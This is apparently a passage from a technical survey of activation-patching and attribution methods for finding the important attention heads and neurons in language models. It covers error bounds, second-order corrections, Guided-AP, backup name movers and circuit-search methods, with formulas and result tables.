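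The first, Blocks, assigns the targets to random blocks and patches each block as a whole. It then patches the members of each block one by one, starting with the block that had the largest effect. With GPT-2's 2,340 targets and blocks of 20, the first stage takes 117 patches. If ten important targets are in ten different blocks, patching all ten individually takes up to 200 more patches.

Hierarchical search nests blocks of targets inside larger blocks. If only one target has an effect and every block splits into c smaller ones, finding that target among N takes about c log_c N patches. This number is smallest when c is e (about 2.72), so Kramár and colleagues used three. For 2,340 targets, the formula then gives about 21 patches. Like other tests of large units, hierarchical search can miss targets whose effects cancel within a block.

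Subsampling patches a new random set in each run, including every target with probability p. The estimate for target n is

(mean effect of the sets that contain n) − (mean effect of the sets that don't)

With p = 0.01, each run patches about 23 of the 2,340 targets, and 1,000 runs include each target about ten times. Every run provides information about every target, but the other patched targets add noise. If targets interact in pairs, the estimate for n is also off by p times the sum of n's interactions. Each run can use a different prompt pair, so the number of runs doesn't have to grow with the dataset, whereas the two block methods have to repeat their patches on every pair.

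The comparison covered Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the largest effects with fewer passes than any of the group methods, even though Kramár and colleagues had tuned the group methods on the results of the same comparison. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text, so it doesn't seem to need closely matched prompts. AtP\* missed fewer targets, but the extra backward passes for GradDrop sometimes took more compute than they saved. On IOI, AtP\* also did notably worse when Kramár and colleagues restored components instead of breaking them, and they could not explain why.

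### A bound on the effects that verification missed

An important target may remain below the cutoff no matter how many of the highest-ranked ones a researcher patches. Kramár and colleagues subsample the untested targets to bound how large the effect of a missed target could be.

For each untested target, let d be the difference between the two means in the subsampling formula. The m₊ sets that contain the target have a standard deviation of s₊ in their effects, and the m₋ sets without it have s₋. To test whether the target's true effect could be as large as θ, they calculate

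t = (θ − |d|) / √(s₊²/m₊ + s₋²/m₋)

A large t is evidence that the effect is smaller than θ. Each untested target's t is converted to a p-value, and the bound at 99% confidence is the smallest θ for which the largest of these p-values is below 1%.

Suppose the target with the largest p-value has d = 0.03 and a denominator of 0.03. With many samples, 99% confidence requires t to be at least 2.33, so the bound is 0.03 + 2.33 × 0.03 = 0.10. If d stayed the same, four times as many runs would halve the denominator and lower the bound to about 0.065.

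The bound needs no correction for the number of targets, because it is wrong only if some target has an effect above θ and the test on that particular target failed, which happens at most 1% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues tried this test on Pythia-12B after setting aside the 1,024 highest-ranked targets. On a single prompt pair, the bound came close to the largest missed effect fairly early. On a dataset with no large missed effect, the bound kept falling as they added samples, and the test took much less compute than patching the 1,024 targets on every pair. The test assumes roughly normal data and additive effects. It also covers only the effects of single patches, so it can't rule out targets that matter only in combination with others.

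### Adding curvature to the estimate

Verification leaves the estimates below the cutoff as they were. *When Attribution Patching Lies* proposes to improve them by adding the next term of the Taylor series. If δ = a′ − a is the change that a patch makes to an activation, the new estimate is

Î₂ = δᵀ∇L(a) + ½δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For an activation with 1,000 entries, H has a million, but the program doesn't need to build the matrix. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ to get a single number, and differentiates that number with respect to a. The result is Hδ, a Hessian-vector product (HVP), and its dot product with δ gives the missing term. This takes one forward pass and two backward passes.

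In the sigmoid example, the patch moved an attention score from 6 to −6. The attention weight changed by −0.995, while the gradient estimate was −0.030. The second derivative at 6 is −0.00245, so the new term is ½ × 144 × (−0.00245) = −0.177, and the estimate becomes −0.21. This is still far too small in magnitude, because the slope and curvature at 6 contain little information about the steep part of the curve near 0.

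Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the patch into K equal steps and apply the formula at the start of each one:

Î_K = Σₖ [(δ/K)ᵀ∇L(aₖ) + δᵀH(aₖ)δ/(2K²)], with aₖ = a + kδ/K

where k runs from 0 to K − 1. The sigmoid example then gives:

| Steps | Estimated change in attention weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.21 | 0.79 |
| 2 | −1.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | −1.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.991 | 0.004 |

With two steps, the second starts at a score of 0, where the slope is steepest and the curvature is zero. The formula extends that slope over the remaining distance of 6, so the second step alone contributes −1.5.

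With K steps, the error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²), where L₃ bounds how fast the Hessian changes along the path. For large patches, this bound may be too loose to be useful. In the example, L₃ is 1/8, so the bound is 36 for one step and 1.4 for five. Both are larger than 1, the most an attention weight can change.

### Accuracy of the second-order correction

The next table adds the one-step and five-step corrections to the earlier comparison of errors on the five heads with the largest measured effects.

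| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-2, year task | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
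| Pythia-410M, year task | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% | 24.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, year task | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | – |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 32.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – |

One correction step reduced the error in every row except Pythia-410M on IOI, where it overshot and more than doubled the error. Five steps reduced the error in every row and did about as well as integrated gradients, which uses the same number of backward passes. The difference between these two methods was statistically significant in two of the nine comparisons, and the five-step correction did better in both.

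Neither method removes most of the error on factual prompts. Using too few points doesn't seem to be the reason, at least on Pythia-410M IOI, where integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. This makes it more likely that the estimates and the exact patches were set up differently, in which case part of the error in the table doesn't come from curvature.

The correction helped less with finding the right heads. On the year task in GPT-2, five steps raised recall at 5 from 70.1% to 83.2%, but raised recall at 20 only from 49.1% to 53.8%.

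For neurons, an easier way to reduce the error is to use the activation after the neuron's nonlinear function, as Kramár and colleagues do. When Zhang and Wang took the activation before the function, attribution patching had a median error of 35.2% on neurons in Pythia-410M, and one correction step lowered this to 11.7%. When they took the activation after the function, the error was 4.3% without any correction.

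This result also weakens their claim that the error comes mostly from later layers. If a = f(z) is the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

d²L/dz² = (dL/da) f″(z) + (d²L/da²) f′(z)²

The first term comes from the neuron's own nonlinear function and the second from the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between the network's curvature, d²L/dz², and the neuron's own, f″(z), but their comparison left out the factor dL/da. That factor varies between neurons in size and sign, so the correlation could be low even if the first term dominated.

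They also report a lower error than AtP\*, but they had to write their own version of it. They describe GradDrop as suppressing the gradients of components whose activation moves to a different region, whereas Kramár and colleagues drop one layer at a time. The comparison may therefore not apply to the original method.

### Screen, flag and fix

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to decide which estimates to trust. Their reliability score is its size relative to the first-order estimate:

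R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Î|)

A high score means that the estimate is less reliable. The procedure has three steps:

1. estimate every effect with attribution patching;
2. flag the components whose score exceeds a threshold, usually between 0.1 and 0.3;
3. apply the second-order correction to the flagged components only.

In the sigmoid example, R is 0.177/0.030, or about 6, so the procedure flags the estimate. But it can miss the opposite error, where the gradient overestimates the effect. If the attention score falls from 0 to −6, the gradient predicts that the attention weight will drop by 1.5, but it actually drops by 0.498. The second derivative at 0 is zero, so R is also zero and the procedure doesn't flag the estimate.

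On 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all estimates, and 36% of those flags were correct. So about 16% of all estimates were bad, and a flagged estimate was a little over twice as likely to be bad as a random one. Elsewhere, Zhang and Wang report that the same threshold flags only 7% of components in this model. They don't explain the difference, but the two samples may contain different proportions of heads and neurons.

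Correcting only the GPT-2 heads that scored above 0.1 on IOI achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, using 28% of the compute. The 28% seems to leave out the compute used for scoring. R contains the same second-order term as the correction, so by the time the program has scored every component, it has already done the computation for correcting each one once. Flagging can save compute only if the next step needs more than a single correction does, as a five-step correction would.

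Head 4.11 shows the procedure at its best. Its measured effect was 0.765, but its estimated effect was 0.174. Its reliability score was 1.32, far above the threshold, and the correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and moved the head from 27th to 12th in the ranking. Correcting every head put all 20 of the most important heads in the top 20. But the corrected estimate for head 4.11 was still only about half the measured effect, and a single exact patch would have given the correct value.

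### The cost of correcting an estimate

Zhang and Wang measure compute in backward passes per head and prompt. A one-step correction takes two, and a five-step correction takes ten. Patching a head exactly takes one forward pass and has no error, so computing a correction separately for each head is slower and less accurate than exact patching. Zhang and Wang had to patch every head exactly to get the measured effects for their table, including all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

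*When Attribution Patching Lies* also describes a faster calculation, which shifts all components together so that two backward passes serve the whole model. But this gives a different quantity. Let Gᵢⱼ be the second derivative of the metric as components i and j move towards their patched values. The correction for component i needs only Gᵢᵢ, but the joint calculation gives

Gᵢᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} Gᵢⱼ

The sum contains the component's interactions with all the others, and it can be much larger than the term needed for the correction. Zhang and colleagues measured interactions among heads in Qwen3-8B on IOI. For the median head, with all 1,152 heads included, the square root of the summed squared interactions was 77 times its own curvature.

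They also timed both operations on factual prompts in this model. One HVP took 0.13 seconds and one exact patch took 0.009 seconds, so an HVP took about as long as 15 patches. Part of the gap is because they ran the patches 16 at a time and the HVPs one at a time.

### Correcting untested estimates with a small sample

Zhang and Wang's later method, Guided-AP, which they developed with Minxing Zheng and published in October 2026, uses exact patches to correct the estimates. It relies on the observation that many components' errors on the same prompt have the same sign, so a few measured errors can help to correct the rest. Zhang and colleagues applied it to all the neurons in one MLP layer at a time, with 256 exact patches per layer:

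1. estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching;
2. sort the neurons by absolute estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw eight at random from each group, which gives a pilot sample of 64;
3. patch the pilot neurons exactly and subtract each estimate from its measured effect to get the error;
4. use the other 192 patches on the largest remaining estimates;
5. keep the measured effects for all 256 patched neurons, and add the median pilot error to every other estimate.

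The median is a better correction than the mean because a few errors are very large. If five pilot errors are −0.010, −0.012, −0.009, −0.011 and 0.300, the median is −0.010, a good correction for most neurons. The mean is 0.052, which would make most estimates worse.

The sample also has to represent typical neurons. In one control, Zhang and colleagues used all 256 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates, then shifted the other estimates by the median error measured on those neurons. This nearly doubled the error on IOI and subject–verb agreement compared with no shift.

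A pilot of 64 is enough because the accuracy of a median depends on the size of the sample more than on the number of neurons. The median of n pilot errors lies between the ½ − t and ½ + t quantiles of all the errors with a probability of at least

1 − 2e^(−2nt²)

For n = 64, this gives a probability of at least 95% that the median is between the 33rd and 67th percentiles, whether the layer has 1,000 neurons or 25,000.

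The pilot uses patches that could have verified more of the largest estimates, and Zhang and colleagues prove exactly when this pays:

reduction in total error = H − E − C

The net reduction in error is H − E − C. H is the error that the best possible shift would remove from the untested estimates, E is the loss from using the pilot median instead of that shift, and C is the extra error that verification alone would have removed. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-9B, H was about 27.4% of the error that verification alone left, E was 0.83 percentage points, and C was 0.34 percentage points, so the net reduction was 26.2%.

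### Results on single prompts

In Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had a lower mean absolute error than verification with the same running time, by 17.4% on IOI, 26.2% on factual prompts and 19.9% on agreement. The error was 11% to 24% lower in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% lower in Qwen3-32B, although only 10 to 40 prompts per task had complete results in that model.

The next table compares several methods on 30 prompts per task in Gemma-2-9B. The error is the sum of the absolute errors in a layer divided by the sum of the absolute effects, and the times are for one layer.

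| Method | IOI error | Seconds | Factual error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches on the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
| The same, ranked by AtP\* | 1.29% | 3.5 | 1.72% | 2.7 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 | 1.76% | 169 |
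| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Exact patches on all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125 | 0% | 53 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than patching the whole layer exactly. It left an error of 1.31%, mainly because the other 14,080 neurons kept their original estimates. Guided-AP did better because it also changed those estimates.

All the errors in the table are small, and the improvement is more in the estimated effect sizes than in which targets the researcher finds. Recall of the ten largest effects was nearly perfect both with Guided-AP and with verification alone. The correction adds the same number to every untested estimate, which doesn't change their signed order. Guided-AP also chooses what to verify from the uncorrected estimates, and it has fewer patches left for the top of the list. The correction is more useful for totals. If 14,000 estimates are each too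 high by 0.0001, their sum is too high by 1.4.

Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the accuracy the researcher needs. On IOI, Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer to get the average error below 1%, compared with 16.4 seconds for verification alone. On agreement, verification needed only 32 patches and 0.4 seconds to reach the same target, a third of the time Guided-AP took. On factual prompts, Guided-AP missed the target because its fixed budget left the average error at 1.2%.

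Part of the shared error may come from rounding. Each effect is measured by subtracting the clean run's logit difference, so a rounding error in that difference shifts all the effects equally. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the final step of the model in double precision without changing the estimates, the reductions in Gemma fell to 10.1%, 23.4% and 15.4%. When they also recalculated the correction from double-precision values, the reductions returned to 16.3%, 25.4% and 20.4%. They didn't run the whole model in double precision, so rounding in earlier layers could still account for some of the shared error.

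### Learning from earlier prompts

If a head's estimate tends to be wrong in the same way on every prompt, a researcher can measure its errors on some prompts and use them on others. Zhang and colleagues tested this on attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made 1,600 exact patches on 50 calibration prompts, starting with the largest estimates on each prompt. From these they fitted

log|error| = α log|estimate| + βᵢ

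where βᵢ is a separate constant for head i, which they moved towards the average if the head had few measurements. On each new prompt, they patched the heads with the largest predicted errors instead of those with the largest estimates. The formula predicts the size of the error because an average of signed errors could mislead. A head whose error is +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the others has an average error of 0, but patching it removes an error of 1 every time.

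They also tried curvature probes as an alternative source of information. A probe assigns a random sign zᵢ to each head, moves all the heads in those directions and computes one HVP. For head i, this gives

zᵢ(Gz)ᵢ = Gᵢᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} Gᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ

The interactions have random signs, so they average to zero over many probes and leave the head's own curvature, Gᵢᵢ. With eight probes per prompt, however, interactions 77 times as large as Gᵢᵢ still leave noise about 27 times as large as Gᵢᵢ. Probes have the advantage of covering every head, while the 1,600 patches covered only 10% to 28%.

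The table shows how much each version reduced the error compared with patching the largest estimates. Each comparison uses the same total compute for both methods over 10,000 prompts, including calibration. A negative number means the error increased.

| Model and task | Measured errors, 16 patches per prompt | Measured errors, 128 patches | Probes, 16 patches | Probes, 128 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
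| Qwen3-8B, IOI | 12% | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | −20% | 2% | −17% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B, agreement | 3% | 4% | 2% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IOI | −29% | 12% | −39% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, factual | −18% | −2% | −5% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 2% | 3% | 1% | 19% |

With 16 patches per prompt, learning increased the error on factual prompts in both models and on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. On factual prompts, the largest estimates already tend to have the largest errors, so there was little to learn. With 128 patches, probes helped in all six cases, even though they are very noisy measures of any one head's curvature.

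These results are for 10,000 prompts, and most are projections from 100 evaluation prompts. Where learning helps, it becomes the better choice after 1,900 to 24,000 prompts with 16 patches each, or after 900 to 15,500 prompts with 128 patches each. For 100 prompts, patching the largest estimates was better in every case. For 1,000 prompts, it was significantly better in 108 of 120 comparisons, and learning was never significantly better.

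Calibration took 384 to 1,050 seconds. A researcher could instead patch all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on roughly 40 to 100 prompts in that time, at 0.009 seconds per patch. That may already be enough to rank the heads, since 100 prompts were enough in Huang's test on GPT-2.

Learning can also make it harder to find important heads, because it directs patches to heads with uncertain estimates instead of those with large ones. In one IOI setting, probes reduced the average error by 11%, but recall of the ten largest effects fell from 99.2% to 97.0%. In some settings with 16 patches, recall fell by 3 to 7 percentage points.

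### Correcting average effects

Researchers who only need each head's average effect over a dataset can skip patching the new prompts. Zhang and colleagues averaged each head's signed errors on the calibration prompts and added the result to that head's average estimate. On factual prompts, this reduced the error of the uncorrected averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B. In the cases where the correction helped, it would save more compute than it used after about 500 to 2,700 prompts.

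On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the same correction increased the error by 52%. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true average error is 0.10, a correction of 0.25 leaves an error of 0.15. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their choice of calibration patches caused the problem. They had measured each head mainly on the prompts where its estimate was large, and its error on those prompts may not be typical. Choosing calibration patches at random would avoid this bias, but more of them would go to heads with little effect.

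### When each strategy pays

Patching the targets with the largest estimates is among the best ways to find the most important ones. To rank targets for a single prompt pair, Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\*. For a dataset, they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons and adding the query-key fix for attention. Whole layers are few enough to patch exactly. If long prompts make even that too slow, they suggest patching in blocks for a single pair and subsampling for a dataset. Researchers who need to avoid missing a large effect should also compute the bound on the untested targets.

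Guided-AP's pilot sample of 64 patches is worthwhile when a study needs the size of every neuron's effect, for example to add the effects up. Learning from earlier prompts is worthwhile only in analyses of thousands of prompts, and researchers should first check on separate prompts that it reduces the error for their model and task. The second-order correction is the hardest to justify, because an exact patch of the same component usually takes less compute.

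## Components that matter only in combination

An exact patch measures the effect of changing one target while the rest of the model works as usual. A researcher who knew this effect for every target could still choose the wrong ones, because removing two components together can do much more or much less damage than their separate effects suggest.

### Two components under both directions

Suppose components x and y each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The logit difference could depend on them in three ways:

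- AND: 2xy, which needs both;
- OR: 2(x + y − xy), which needs only one of them;
- sum: x + y.

In all three cases, the logit difference is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table shows how much this difference falls when a researcher breaks components in the clean run (noising), and how much it rises when the researcher restores them in the corrupted run (denoising). Positive numbers mean a component helps.

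| Combination | Break one | Break both | Restore one | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| OR | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Breaking one component at a time reveals an AND pair and misses an OR pair, while restoring one at a time does the reverse. Attribution patching misses the same pairs because the slope of the OR formula in x is 2(1 − y), which is zero in the clean run, and the slope of the AND formula in x is 2y, which is zero in the corrupted run.

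Alongside the OR pair, the model might have two minor components, z and w, which contribute 0.3 and 0.2 on their own. Breaking one component at a time then gives exact effects of 0 for x and y, 0.3 for z and 0.2 for w. A researcher who removes the top two, z and w, lowers the logit difference by 0.5, but removing x and y would have lowered it by 2.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, apply the same three types to the edges that lead into a component. They show that the smallest fully faithful circuit contains every AND and sum edge, but only one edge from each OR group. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour contains every OR and sum edge, but only one edge from each AND group. The best circuit for reproducing a behaviour can therefore differ from the best one for disabling it.

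Chen and colleagues tell the types apart by running one noising search and one denoising search. Edges that only the noising search finds belong to AND groups, edges that only the denoising search finds belong to OR groups, and edges that both find belong to sums. If one search is stricter than the other, some sum edges are misclassified as AND or OR edges.

### One head and the rest of the model

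Few real components form a pure AND or OR. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the model by comparing the two directions:

loss from breaking − gain from restoring = Y(clean) − Y(broken) − Y(restored) + Y(corrupted)

Y is the logit difference in each of the four runs. This interaction is +2 for each component of the AND pair above, −2 for the OR pair and 0 for the sum. It also equals

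δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and H̄ is an average of the metric's second derivatives. Interactions therefore tend to be larger when the two prompts differ more. On IOI in GPT-2 small, ranking all 144 heads by breaking and by restoring gave a rank correlation of 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but only 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the second figure was as low as 0.15.

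Restoring heads and breaking them missed different important heads. Restoring head 9.9, a name mover, gained 2.575, the most of any head, but breaking it lost only 0.294, which ranked 12th. Nine heads that detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues broke heads, but only one of them did when they restored heads. These nine heads supply information that later heads need, and restoring one of them alone does little while the later heads still have corrupted inputs.

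Small test models may not have components that matter only in combination. Of 129 programs compiled with Tracr, 99 had no measurable interactions, so a search method that succeeds on them could still fail on a trained model.

The drop in performance from breaking a set of components is the sum of the drops from breaking each one alone, plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million such subsets, including 325 pairs. The interaction terms can be large. Breaking the 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but breaking all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Breaking the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already broken.

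### Backup name movers in GPT-2 small

In self-repair, later components make up for the removal of an earlier one. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. The best-known case is in the IOI circuit, where Wang and colleagues found eight backup name movers by removing the three primary ones.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this repair. Removing the three primary heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Also holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, for a total loss of about 0.85 instead of 0.28. The backups' response had therefore hidden about two thirds of the loss.

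Normalisation amplifies the remaining outputs when a large one is removed, which could account for some of the growth in the backups' effects. But about 80% of that growth remained when Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation at its original scale.

However, not all eight heads behave like backups. Four of them resemble name movers most closely, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured about the same effect with or without the primaries for three of these four (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10). Breaking head 10.2 lost 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 after the primaries were removed. Head 11.2 hurt by 0.36 in the intact model but helped by 0.24 without the primaries.

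A backup that is completely inactive until the primary fails is harder to find than either member of an OR pair. For example, let s be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The primary A outputs s, the backup B outputs s(1 − A), and the logit difference is 2(A + B). On the clean prompt, A is 1 and B is 0.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Break A | B rises to 1, no loss |
| Break B | no loss |
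| Break A and B | loss of 2 |
| Restore A | gain of 2 |
| Restore B | no gain |

Patching B alone has no effect in either direction because its output is 0 on both prompts. Attribution patching therefore also gives it a score of zero. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model can always distinguish an inactive backup from a component that does nothing.

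### Scoring again after removing the primaries

If the researcher already knows the primaries, there is a fairly simple solution. Conditional co-ablation (CoAx), the method that Gong and colleagues propose, scores a component u as

(size of u's ablation effect with the primaries removed) − (size of its effect in the intact model)

In the example above, B's effect grows from zero to a loss of 2. If we didn't subtract each head's effect in the intact model, heads that are always important would also rank at the top.

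The next table shows how well several scores separated the eight backups from the other 133 heads, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching, intact model | 0.650 |
| EAP-IG, intact model | 0.581 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop, intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation, primaries removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in ablation effect (CoAx) | 0.941 |
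| Growth in AtP\* score | 0.938 |

The method in the last row is the most useful for a researcher with limited compute, because it uses gradients and does almost as well as CoAx, which ablates each of the 141 heads twice. Recovery also depended on removing the right heads. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave CoAx an AUC of only about 0.40.

The test favours scores of this type, though, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by their effects after removing the primaries. Gong and colleagues compared CoAx with how much repair each head actually carried out in other groups of heads. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12.

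### Learning which edges to keep

Some methods intervene on many components at once, so researchers don't have to identify the primary components in advance. Edge Pruning, introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), gives every edge a mask value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the edge's own activation, 0 replaces it with the corrupted one, and values in between mix the two. Gradient descent adjusts all the values to keep the output close to the full model's while removing a chosen share of the edges.

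At intermediate mask values, the gradient can reflect interactions between components. If x and y are both at 0.5, the slope in x is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 for the OR pair and 2 × 0.5 = 1 for the AND pair. But as y approaches 1, the OR slope in x falls to zero, and the pressure to remove edges can then eliminate x. This is why Chen and colleagues conclude that learned masks recover only part of an OR group when the search uses noising.

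Edge Pruning also takes a lot of compute. It used 32 H100 GPUs for CodeLlama-13B, and each circuit size requires a separate training run.

### Matryoshka Attribution

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, train one ranking for all circuit sizes. Each component i has a score sᵢ, which starts at zero. Each training step then:

1. draws a random number k between 1 and N − 1, where N is the number of components;
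2. finds the constant c for which Σσ(sᵢ + c) = k, where σ is the sigmoid function;
3. gives each component a share αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c) of its own output and a share 1 − αᵢ of its corrupted output;
4. runs the model and adjusts the scores to favour the correct answer.

For scores of 2, 0 and −2, the shares are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when k = 2. Every share rises with k, so smaller circuits fit inside larger ones, like the Russian dolls the method is named after.

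Arora and colleagues report that the method ranks first on the MIB leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. In their own tests, it also beat exact patching, integrated gradients and GIM. These results use CPR, a metric that gives circuits higher scores for exceeding the full model's logit difference. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this and also report how often small circuits preferred the correct answer. On that measure, the standard version of the method did better than integrated gradients in some settings and slightly worse in others.

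The training objective keeps a set of components and corrupts the rest. Once one member of an OR pair ranks high, the other adds little, so training barely raises its rank. The ranking therefore suits researchers who want a small working circuit, but it may place backups too low for those who want to disable a behaviour.

### Witnesses and sampled sets in JuntaLearner

JuntaLearner trains in the opposite way, by breaking the selected set and leaving the rest of the model intact. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, base it on a quantity that combines sampled sets with witnesses, which are downstream components held at their original values. For a set M and witnesses W, the loss is

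Y(clean, W held) − Y(clean, M broken, W held)

In the example with the inactive backup, breaking A alone has no effect because B rises from 0 to 1. Making B a witness holds it at 0, so breaking A then loses 2. But making a component a witness only stops its output from changing. In the plain OR pair, y is already 1, so holding it there doesn't reveal the importance of x, and only a set that contains both x and y does.

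Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that averaging over witness sets reversed the order of the primary and backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Without witnesses, the backups had a loss of 0.74 and the primaries 0.14. With them, the primaries had a loss of 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The backups' loss changed little, which fits the evidence that several of them are active even when the primaries work normally.

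JuntaLearner can't test every set, so it learns which ones to sample. Each candidate has a logit, a number that determines how likely it is to be drawn. One step works as follows:

1. add random noise to every logit and take the k highest candidates as a set;
2. repeat this to get several sets and, if the researcher wants witnesses, choose some at random from the components downstream of each set;
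3. break each set on the same prompt pairs and measure the loss;
4. adjust the logits to make sets with large losses more likely.

A candidate is either in a set or not, which gives no gradient, so the backward pass uses a smooth approximation of the selection.

JuntaLearner starts with a large set size k and gradually reduces it. On GPT-2 small, the default sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1. A random set of 20 of the model's 144 heads has a 1.8% probability of containing a particular pair, compared with 0.03% for a set of three. Large sets are therefore more likely to include heads that interact, and the smaller sets that follow help separate the important heads from those that happened to be drawn with them. JuntaLearner moves to the next size early if the leading candidates stop changing.

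JuntaLearner ranks candidates by their gradients summed over all steps. It doesn't use the logits because the optimiser rescales each candidate's updates, which removes most of the information about effect size. Before summing, it scales each step's gradients to a similar total length, then limits each candidate's contribution at any step to three times its typical size. If a candidate's usual contribution is 0.01 and one draw gives 0.5, that draw counts as 0.03. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe these as engineering choices. The ranking therefore doesn't directly estimate the quantity with witnesses, and its quality has to be tested by experiment.

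### Kill, net and the circuit recognition score

For these experiments, Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced two measures of what happens when a circuit C is broken. Kill measures necessity:

kill(C) = (loss from breaking C) / (loss from breaking all candidates)

A value of 1 means that breaking the circuit does as much damage as breaking every candidate, and the value can be higher than 1. With the losses of 4.75 and 3.68 from the earlier experiment, the 26-head IOI circuit would have a kill of 1.29.

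Net measures whether the damage is specific to the task:

net(C) = min(1, kill(C)) − mean over other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

For example, if a circuit has a kill of 0.8 on its own task and 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2 on four others, the mean damage to the others is 0.1 and the net is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The negative value counts as zero so that improving one task can't make up for damaging another.

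The circuit recognition score (CRS) summarises kill, net or faithfulness across circuit sizes. It caps each value at 1 and, unlike CPR and CMD, averages over circuit size on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 1 to 2 heads counts about as much as the range from 10 to 20.

### Results on three models

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested JuntaLearner on the attention heads of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The five tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, induction and tracking objects in boxes. The table gives the mean CRS over the 15 model–task combinations and the lowest CRS for net. Except in the row marked otherwise, the patching and gradient methods rank heads by signed effect, from most to least helpful.

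| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned per task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one default per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact single-head patching | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| The same, ranked by absolute effect | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
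| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

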